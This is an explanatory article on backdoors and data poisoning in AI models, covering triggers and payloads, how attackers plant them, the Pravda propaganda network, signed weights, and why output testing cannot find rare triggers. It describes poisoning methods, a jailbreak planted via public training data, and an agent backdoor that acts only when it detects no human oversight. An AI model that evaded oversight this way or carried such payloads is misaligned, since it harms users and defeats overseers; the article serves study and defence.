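# Why output checks miss deliberate backdoors in AI models, and what provenance and signed weights can add

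## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and what is an output check?

A backdoor in an AI model is deliberately placed behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On every other input, the model answers as its users expect. Security researchers also call a backdoor a trojan, and IARPA, the research agency of the United States intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI on ways to detect trojans in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant through normal testing, and it counts large language models as an unsolved security problem.

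Backdoors are hard to detect largely because people mostly judge a model by asking it questions and looking at the answers, and whoever plants a backdoor plans for this.

### Weights, training and checkpoints

A February 2026 Microsoft post about a backdoor scanner divides a language model into code and weights. The weights are large tables of numbers, and the code runs a prompt through them to produce an answer. Most of the arithmetic is simple. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write one layer of a neural network as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a table of weights wᵢ, adds a second set of stored numbers bᵢ, and applies a simple fixed function φ to each result. A model stacks many layers, and the last one gives the output, which in a language model is a probability for each possible next piece of text.

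A model's weights are set by training rather than by hand. The developer starts with weights that do nothing useful, runs examples through the model, and uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error. After enough rounds, the weights reflect whatever regularities the examples contained, including ones the developer never noticed.

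Large models are trained in stages. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define pre-training as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the model to a particular task. Often one company does the pre-training and another does the fine-tuning. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The file that a user downloads is the checkpoint that the developer chose to release.

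A backdoor in weights is therefore unlike a backdoor in ordinary software, where the secret entrance is a passage of code that a reviewer can in principle read. In a table of several billion numbers, no single entry corresponds to the instruction "if this phrase appears, do that". (Model files can also carry ordinary malware, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. Microsoft treats that as a separate and better-understood risk, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. Such a scanner has nothing to find in a file whose only fault is its numbers.)

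### Trigger and payload

Suppose a railway company fine-tunes a model to answer questions about train times, and somebody on the project adds a backdoor. Whenever a message contains the code word "marzipan-forty", the model prints only "The heron has landed". The code word is the trigger. The payload is whatever the model does when the trigger is present, which here is printing the fixed phrase. A passenger who asks about the 9.15 gets the right answer, and so does a tester who asks ten thousand timetable questions without the code word.

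Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built small models of roughly this kind. They correctly answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" even when the user suggests Quito. When the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, they agree with the user's wrong suggestion. Khilar reports two measures for each model, both used throughout this field. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged, here at about 0.88.

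The 2017 paper by Gu et al. that introduced backdoors in neural networks formally defines two requirements for a backdoored model. First, it must reach the user's target accuracy on a private set of test examples that the attacker never sees, because the user will otherwise reject it. Second, whenever an input has a certain secret property, the model's output must differ from what an honestly trained model would give. Passing the user's test is therefore one of the attacker's goals. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), the attacker's training objective includes both requirements, with one term to preserve normal behaviour and another to enforce the triggered behaviour.

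The *BadNets* experiments show how little a backdoor can change a model's accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of American street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign bore a small yellow square, like a Post-it note. The backdoored model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained version, and the backdoor worked on 90.3% of stop signs with the square. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was about five points lower. A careful tester might have caught this, but only by comparing the model with an honestly trained version, which a customer who outsources the training does not have. The team then retrained the backdoored network on Swedish signs, as a customer might, and some of the damage survived. When the trigger was present, the retrained network was 61.6% accurate, against 70.2% for a network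 retrained from the honest original, though it did slightly better on clean images (74.9% against 72.7%).

A trigger can be a word, a sticker, a topic, a date in the prompt, or a combination of conditions. Vassilev and colleagues add that it has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise the model would misbehave for ordinary users and reveal the backdoor.

The word "deliberately" in the definition also matters. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop comparable weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. So a defender who finds that an odd input produces an odd output can't conclude from that alone that someone planted the behavior. Attackers can exploit accidental weaknesses too.

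### Four ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data or the training process, by editing stored weights, or by replacing the model file on its way to the user. These routes differ mostly in the access the attacker needs.

An attacker needs the least access to plant a backdoor through training data. Developers gather pre-training text from across the internet, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that publishers may distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and serve different content from them. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters, although a few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach because most of it comes from private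 sources. The attacker usually needs an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them.

Control of the training process gives an attacker more freedom. In the main scenario of *BadNets*, a customer sends a cloud provider the design of a network and the data, and gets weights back. The customer can't see the training, so the provider can add examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or alter the weights by hand. Employees have similar opportunities. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by manipulating code. The report gives few details and doesn't mention a hidden trigger, but it suggests that even a junior employee can have enough access to tamper with training.

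Editing a model's weights directly requires no training data, only write access to a stored checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne rank such edits as a lower priority because they expect tampering to leave traces. Weights set to zero are visible, and random noise makes the loss jump above the values logged for earlier checkpoints. This reasoning seems right for edits that damage a model but too optimistic for edits that insert a backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures* includes attacks that write the link between trigger and behaviour into the weights themselves. These attacks are designed to preserve performance on clean inputs, so the loss on clean data would probably change little.

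In a replacement attack, the user receives a tampered model, while the developer's copy of the original weights can remain unchanged. An attacker may break into the server that hosts the download, or upload a tampered model under a name that closely resembles a well-known one. Researchers have already demonstrated the second method.

It is unclear how often backdoor attacks happen outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and that TrojAI detectors found no coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories. Banerjee and Aarne hold that attacks are already occurring. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and who could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The two accounts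 conflict less than they seem to, since this was one person's demonstration rather than a coordinated campaign. The lack of findings is also weak evidence that backdoors are absent, because their makers design them to escape notice.

### Output checks before release and in use

An output check is any test or monitor that judges a model by its answers. It needs only black-box access, the ability to send queries and read replies. Methods that search the model's weights are not output checks, and they require white-box access, which also lets the tester read the weights.

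Before release, developers and outside examiners test the model. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or a set way of scoring, and do red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. They may also commission an audit, a more formal examination by a separate team, which counts as an output check if the team works from the model's answers. The main advantage of these tests is that they happen before any user can be harmed. However, testers see answers only to the prompts they send. If they never send "marzipan-forty", they will find nothing wrong with the railway model, and their results will be accurate for the prompts they tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the growing difficulty of reliable testing before deployment among the main developments of the preceding year. That difficulty applies to testing in general,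 even without an adversary who holds a secret phrase.

After release, an operator can monitor the model's answers to real users and block or flag suspicious ones. The operator doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker supplies it, but the monitor must recognise the payload after the model produces it and before it takes effect. A line about a heron in the middle of a timetable enquiry is easy to spot. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a harder case, a coding assistant that plants subtle security flaws in certain companies' software at a rate within the normal range for machine-written code, so that each flaw looks like an ordinary mistake. Reese and colleagues also describe AdaptiveBackdoor, a proof of concept in which an AI agent (a model that carries out actions on a computer) first checks whether a human is overseeing it, for example by looking for a setting that switches off user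 confirmation. It delivers its payload only if it finds no oversight.

A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor the traffic. Once people download the weights and run the model on their own machines, only they can monitor its inputs and outputs.

### Digests and digital signatures

One defence against a swapped model file is to compare files instead of checking the model's answers. It uses a hash function, which computes a short string, called a digest, from a file of any size. With the widely used function SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full digest has 64 characters, whether the input is a five-letter word or a model that fills several hard disks. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one byte gives an unrelated digest, and no one knows how to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

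A user who has the right digest can therefore tell whether a download is the right file, but users may not have the right digest or may not check it. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which in 2017 was a popular wiki of ready-trained image models. Its entries normally listed a digest made with an older function, SHA1. One popular model, with 49 stars and 24 comments, had a listed digest that did not match its file. The mismatch was probably due to an innocent update, but none of the comments mentioned it. Another 22 entries had no digest at all. An attacker who could edit the wiki could also list a tampered file with that file's own valid digest. Someone has to vouch for the digest, and the paper recommended that repositories require digital signatures.

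A digital signature uses a pair of keys that their owner generates together. The owner signs with the private key, which stays secret, and publishes the other key so that anyone can check the signatures. In an example of RSA, one of the oldest schemes, with numbers far smaller than real ones, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's digest is 4.

- To sign, the publisher computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. That is the signature.
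- To verify, a user computes 16³ = 4,096 and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 4. It matches the digest, so the signature is valid.
- If someone alters the file so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4, and the check fails.

A forger would need a number whose cube leaves 5 after division by 33, and a minute of trial and error produces 14. Real systems replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which rules out trial and error. To work out the private key from the public one, the forger would have to split that number into its prime factors (here 3 and 11), and nobody knows how to do this at that size on any existing computer. So anyone can check a signature, but for practical purposes only the holder of the private key can make one. No one has proved that forgery is this hard, but the assumption has survived decades of attempts to break it.

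A publisher can use this asymmetry to sign the digests of its weights. An attacker can also use it to build a backdoor that is triggered by any message with a valid signature under the attacker's public key, rather than by a fixed code word. An auditor could read the public key and understand the test completely, but still be unable to write a message that triggers the backdoor.

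## How does poisoning by popularity differ from poisoning by trigger?

Poisoning by popularity means repeating a claim or slant so often in public text that a model trained on that text adopts it in ordinary answers. For example, a rival coach operator might post thousands of forum comments claiming that the railway company's night train has no heating. If the company's model learns from those comments, it may repeat the claim to any passenger who asks about the night train. Poisoning by trigger means adding a small number of training examples that tie a payload to a trigger, as with "marzipan-forty" and the heron, and that leave ordinary answers unchanged. Both are called data poisoning, and warnings about one sometimes cite figures from research on the other.

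*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of poisoning. The team trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and poisoned 0.1% of the training text. Three of the attacks used a trigger meant to make the model print gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught models to prefer one product to another, or to get a fact wrong, such as whether California is larger than Texas. After the team fine-tuned the models into chatbots, the gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. With the fourth attack, anyone who asked about California could get the false answer.

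### Who meets the result, and what a checker must know

A model that has learned a popular falsehood repeats it to everyone who asks about the subject, including testers and journalists. A checker can recognise it by knowing the right answer or looking it up, without knowing anything about the attacker. If the falsehood appears only after a rare trigger, knowing the right answer doesn't help a checker who doesn't know the trigger, and there are far more possible triggers than anyone could test.

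The two attacks also differ in what the attacker has to do once the model is in use. Once the coach operator's comments are in the training data, the operator has nothing left to do, but it can't choose which passengers hear the claim. A trigger has to reach the model, so the attacker can type it or leave it in text that the model will read later. Anthropic gives the example of a trigger phrase on a web page that makes a model useless whenever it retrieves that page. Some triggers, such as a date, require nothing further from the attacker.

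### Why a rare trigger needs so little text

Training pushes a model's predicted probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. Suppose the training text has *t* passages that give the true answer to a question and *f* that give a false one. If the model gives the false answer probability *p*, its total loss on these passages is −*f* log *p* − *t* log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = *f* / (*f* + *t*). With 250 false passages and 10,000 true ones, *p* is about 2.4%. If the developer doubles the training text and the true passages grow to 20,000, *p* falls to about 1.2%, and the attacker needs 500 false passages to bring it back to 2.4%. With a rare trigger, no honest text contains the phrase, so *t* is zero and *p* is 1 however much other text there is.

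Unlike lookup tables, real models generalise from similar text, so a model will at first respond to an unfamiliar code word as if it weren't there. It learns the exception only through repeated adjustments to its weights. The calculation therefore can't show how many examples a trigger needs, though it does suggest that the size of the training set might not matter much.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500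 documents through each training set, all with a trigger phrase followed by random text. They scored the results by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability of an average token, so gibberish scores high. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor.

A hundred documents were not enough at any model size. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. "Near-constant" in the title is fair but not exact. In Anthropic's chart of the 250-document runs, perplexity rises last and least for the 600-million-parameter model, by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the curves mostly overlap.

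The team found the same dependence on absolute numbers with a trigger that switched an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. The Llama model also behaved normally when they used a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester who tries a similar phrase gets no hint that it is close.

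### What the 250-document result leaves open

Souly and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters and did not check whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic fine-tuning. Their pre-training payloads were also very simple. Printing gibberish is probably among the easiest things to teach, and Zhang and colleagues could not get a lasting backdoor against safety training even when they poisoned 0.1% of the data, a far larger share. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) rightly treats Souly and colleagues' result as making such attacks more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

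The figure of 250 counts only the documents that reach the model, and an attacker would have to make many more attempts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the difference for comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. In simulations, about 72% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of success, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated posting, but it would be more conspicuous than posting 250 documents.

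Later experiments mostly suggest that larger models are easier to poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), attack success rose steadily from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. The payload was again a fixed string, and the experiments stopped far short of commercial scale. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to a model. A 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one and remained slightly more accurate on clean inputs. Some of those runs were single trials, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, neither result suggests that larger models will be more resistant to poisoning.

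Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. That advantage depends on holding the data, so someone who downloads only the weights doesn't have it.

### How much text a popular falsehood needs

The evidence on popularity looks different. Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with a small share of comments that favoured one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. They checked which company each model was more likely to favour in new sentences. At a fixed share of poisoned text, the shift stayed roughly the same as the models grew. But each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a share of 0.1% the smallest read about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest about 52 million, twenty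 times as many for a similar effect. This evidence is indirect, since no run held the number of comments fixed while the clean text grew, but it fits the idea that repeating a claim has less effect when the model reads more clean text.

Later fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the slant from larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the slant, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

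Cleaning the data also affects the two kinds of poison differently. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the signal of gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted beliefs. That makes sense, because rewriting is supposed to remove noise and keep the text's claims.

A small amount of poison may not lower a model's general quality enough for a developer to notice. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied untargeted corruption and found that the damage to performance on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. It used larger shares than the backdoor studies and did not test backdoors. If the pattern holds at smaller shares, though, a share of 0.00016% would cause almost no damage to that performance.

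### Do chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims?

The best-known suspected case of poisoning by popularity is the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories. A France 24 report in the AI Incident Database puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project coined the phrase "LLM grooming" for this tactic, but its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, mentions only a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

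In March 2025 the disinformation monitor NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's falsehoods about a third of the time. The test used 15 of the network's false stories, according to The Decoder. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit in a Harvard journal, disputes the size of the effect. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, choosing obscure ones, and counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that endorsed it.

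Much of the gap between 33% and 5% may come from the choice of questions. The 34 answers that cited Pravda sites all came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's own and 20 from prompts the researchers had modelled on particular Pravda stories. The audit attributes this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. In the calculation above, a data void is a question with a small *t*, where a modest amount of false text can determine the answer. So a falsehood about an obscure laboratory takes much less text to plant than one about who started a war, but fewer people will ask about it.

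Both audits are about a year and a half old and cover models that their makers have since replaced. In an informal retest from November 2025, published on the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's stories as false. A larger problem is that the chatbots in the Harvard journal's audit could search the web. A chatbot that finds a Pravda article online may repeat it even if its weights contain nothing from Pravda, and its operator can fix that by blocking the site.

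*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at training data instead. The lab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It could not test whether models had absorbed these pages, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023. Tests on older material gave mixed results. The model completed a false RT story about biological laboratories almost word for word when given the opening sentence, and Common Crawl had archived that story at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Completing an article from its first sentence is also a weaker effect than asserting its claims in answer to a question.

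DFRLab cites the 250-document study as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, but leaves out the trigger. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can control what a model writes after a phrase that almost nobody types. Their result doesn't establish that 250 articles can change what a model tells people about Ukraine, because those articles would compete with an enormous amount of other text.

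### Medical falsehoods and checks against known facts

Testers can still miss a popular falsehood if they ask the wrong questions. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, mixed false medical claims into the training data of language models. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers but did about as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks, probably because exam-style questions cover few of the poisoned subjects and a good average hides a few dangerous errors.

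In the same study, Alber and colleagues found a check that worked much better. They extracted the medical claims from each answer and looked for them in a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links, for example between a drug and the diseases it treats. This caught much of the harmful content. The check required only a trustworthy record of medical knowledge, with no information about who had poisoned the data or how.

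The check would also catch a false medical claim caused by a trigger, if the check was running at the time. It would not find the backdoor during testing, because without the trigger the model makes no false claim to look up. It also doesn't cover payloads such as a malicious command.

### Backdoors tied to a common topic

Some attacks share features of both kinds. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work on T5, an older language model, in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to give chosen words and phrases a negative slant. If the phrase is a prime minister's name, the attack has a trigger and needs few poisoned examples, but ordinary users will set it off every day.

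A tester can find such a backdoor by thinking of the topic. Suppose an examiner lists 5,000 politicians, companies, countries and products that somebody might want to favour or harm, and asks 20 questions about each. That makes 100,000 queries, which a program can send quite cheaply. Recognising the slant takes some care, since a negative answer about a company may simply be accurate. One method is to ask the same questions about comparable companies and look for a difference that the facts don't explain. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of subversion for this reason: standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. (They worry more about models with a hidden loyalty, which might need no trigger.)

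The attacker can make the search harder by adding conditions. If the slant appears only when a member of one of 50 professions asks about the topic on a particular day of the year, the examiner's 5,000 topics become more than 91 million combinations. The added conditions also mean that fewer users will encounter the payload. There is no sharp point at which a topic becomes a secret trigger, but each extra condition makes the right combination harder to guess.

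### The record of real cases

Banerjee and Aarne state that Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), a blog post that Pliny co-wrote with Figueroa. Pliny had published a repository of prompts for getting past the safety rules of more than 25 models. Without a web connection, R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt referred to Pliny and this work. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained on the repository.

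That may well be true, but the post infers it from the model's behaviour and shows no training data. It also reports no comparisons, such as the same request with a different name, or the same prompt on a model that had never seen the repository. R1 might have learned of Pliny from other pages and played along, or it might have complied with any request of that type. The prompt was also public, which would be unusual for a secret trigger. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reported a similar episode from about the same time, in which Pliny said he had broken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max by having its search tool fetch text he had planted online. That attack did not depend on training. The DeepSeek case is therefore suggestive, but the source does not establish that the model was "successfully backdoored".

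Broader lists of data poisoning don't add a confirmed case of an attacker's secret trigger in a deployed language model. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) gives four examples: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted through conversation in 2016; manipulations of Wikipedia and an image dataset; the Pravda network; and a study of a model for dosing the drug warfarin. Hershkovitz treats poison that lies dormant until a crisis as a separate problem.

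Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. In November 2026 Microsoft described Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (a neuron is a single unit of the network). Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use it. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes a security executive who thinks the research justifies preparation but that the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence". Microsoft's statement covers only this technique, and a company can report only the attacks it can detect.

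The public record contains a real campaign of mass publication, whose effect on models is disputed, and many laboratory backdoors, but no confirmed use of a backdoor by criminals or states. This is partly because mass publication is easier to observe, since anyone can read Pravda's articles and ask a chatbot about their claims.

### Why a signature doesn't help against a popular falsehood

Suppose the railway company trains its model on the forum comments, believes the result is sound, and signs the weights. A passenger downloads the file and confirms that the signature is valid, but the model still claims that the night train has no heating. The signature correctly shows that the passenger has exactly the weights the company released, but the falsehood was already in them when the company signed them. The same applies to a trigger that entered through web text before signing.

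Signing addresses the narrower threat of someone changing the file after the publisher has signed it, whether the change plants a trigger or a false fact. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that verified the publisher's signature would reject a copy altered this way after signing, even if none of its doctors could spot the false facts.

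The useful defenses against text that was false before training began apply to the training data. Developers can filter what they collect, and DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl before the next generation of models is trained on them. A record of the training data would at least let an investigator see which of the false pages were included.

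## Why can testing not go through all possible triggers?

Trying every possible trigger takes too long even when the trigger is short. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, different strings of three tokens. Trying each string once, at a million prompts a second, would take about 32 years. There are 10¹⁰ times as many strings of five tokens, so trying those would take about 320 billion years. The railway model's "marzipan-forty" would probably be four or five tokens long.

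No tester runs a million prompts a second, which is 86 billion a day. Deployed models receive billions of queries a day, and typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The count also assumes that the trigger works on its own. If "marzipan-forty" works only inside a question about train times, the tester has to put every candidate into such a question.

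Packing many candidate triggers into one long prompt helps only a little. A tester can arrange 10¹⁵ tokens so that every three-token string occurs exactly once (a de Bruijn sequence) and feed them to the model in long pieces. The model then processes 10¹⁵ tokens instead of 3 × 10¹⁵, which is still far too many. A trigger also may not work in the middle of a page of nonsense.

### What a run of clean tests proves

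In practice, testers send a sample of prompts. If each prompt contains the trigger with probability *p*, then *N* independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Chance that a test prompt contains the trigger | 520 tests all miss | 2,100 tests all miss | 100,000 tests all miss | 1,000,000 tests all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
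| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The two smaller test counts are the sizes of real test suites. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed eight public suites for a security company's research lab and found that each contained 250 to 2,100 prompts. Suites of this size are large enough to detect a fault that affects one prompt in a hundred, but even the largest will usually miss a fault that affects one in ten thousand.

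The same formula shows which values of *p* a clean result rules out. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*N*. This is the 95% upper bound on *p* after *N* clean tests. Doctors use it for complications they haven't yet seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

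After a million clean tests, the upper bound on the trigger's frequency is three in a million. If the test prompts closely resemble what ordinary users type and the service handles a billion queries a day, up to 3,000 of those queries could still contain the trigger. If the tester instead draws three-token strings at random, and only one possible string is the trigger, each draw has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of finding it and a million draws have a one-in-a-billion chance. For a 95% chance, the tester needs 3 × 10¹⁵ draws, three times as many as an exhaustive search, because random draws repeat some strings.

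Even the upper bound of three in a million is too low if the tests are not independent. Test writers often produce prompts by rephrasing a smaller set of templates, and a model tends to respond alike to all versions of a template. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If each template has 25 versions and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1, a million tests are equivalent to roughly 294,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about ten in a million.

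### When the attacker chooses the input

A small *p* means that the test prompts rarely contain the trigger, but it doesn't limit how often an attacker's prompts contain it. The person who planted "marzipan-forty" types it and gets the payload on the first attempt, so for the same model *p* can be less than three in a million for the tester and 1 for the attacker. Surgeons can use the 3/*N* rule because the next patient will probably resemble the previous ones and nobody is trying to cause the complication.

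Kaur makes the same point with a short argument. Suppose a model does harm only on certain inputs, which test prompts almost never include but real use almost always does. A clean test result is then nearly certain, and so is harm in use. To infer from a clean test how the model will behave in deployment, the tester must also assume something about how test inputs relate to real ones. If an attacker has a secret trigger, the tester cannot assume that the two are alike.

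Newer statistical methods still depend on a link between test inputs and deployment inputs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing. It adapts a technique for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a species not yet seen. After each test, the method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a new kind of failure, and the developer can stop once the bound is low enough. This is useful for accidental failures in coding agents, which the paper tests it on. However, the basic guarantee assumes that test inputs come from the same fixed distribution as deployment inputs. An extension allows the two to differ, but the developer would have to know how an attacker's inputs differ, and therefore already know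 something about the trigger.

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in testing. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it doesn't give one during the test. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. When they forecast the risk in 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that adversaries don't adapt. The method also needs some queries that come close to causing a failure. A backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger would probably produce none, so the forecast would miss it.

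### Bounds on black-box evaluation

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns these observations into theorems about how well any evaluator can estimate a model's risk from its answers. The theorems compare a safe model with an unsafe one that meets a trigger with probability ε in testing and at least δ in deployment, where δ > ε. *L* is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

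The passive bound covers an evaluator who draws *m* independent test inputs. Whatever formula the evaluator uses to estimate deployment risk from the results, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is again the chance that every test misses the trigger. When that happens, the two models produce the same results, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both, which can't be right for both.

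For example, let ε be one in a billion, *m* a million, δ one in a hundred, and *L* equal to 1. The unsafe model then has an average deployment risk 0.01 higher than the safe one, and no estimate can guarantee an expected error below about 0.0025. Rearranging the 3/*N* rule shows that the evaluator needs about 3/ε tests, or three billion, for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

The adaptive bound covers an evaluator who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. Srivastava scatters the triggers among all possible inputs with a randomly drawn function, so each new query has the same probability ε of hitting one, whatever the evaluator has learned. The chance of finding a trigger in *m* queries is therefore at most *m*ε, and the worst-case expected error is at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε). This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it has ε in place of δ. In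 the example above, it guarantees an error of only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Triggers scattered at random are as rare for ordinary users as for testers, so the average risk from them is tiny. For triggers to be common in deployment but not in testing, somebody has to know where they are. Srivastava covers that case with a separate theorem based on cryptography.

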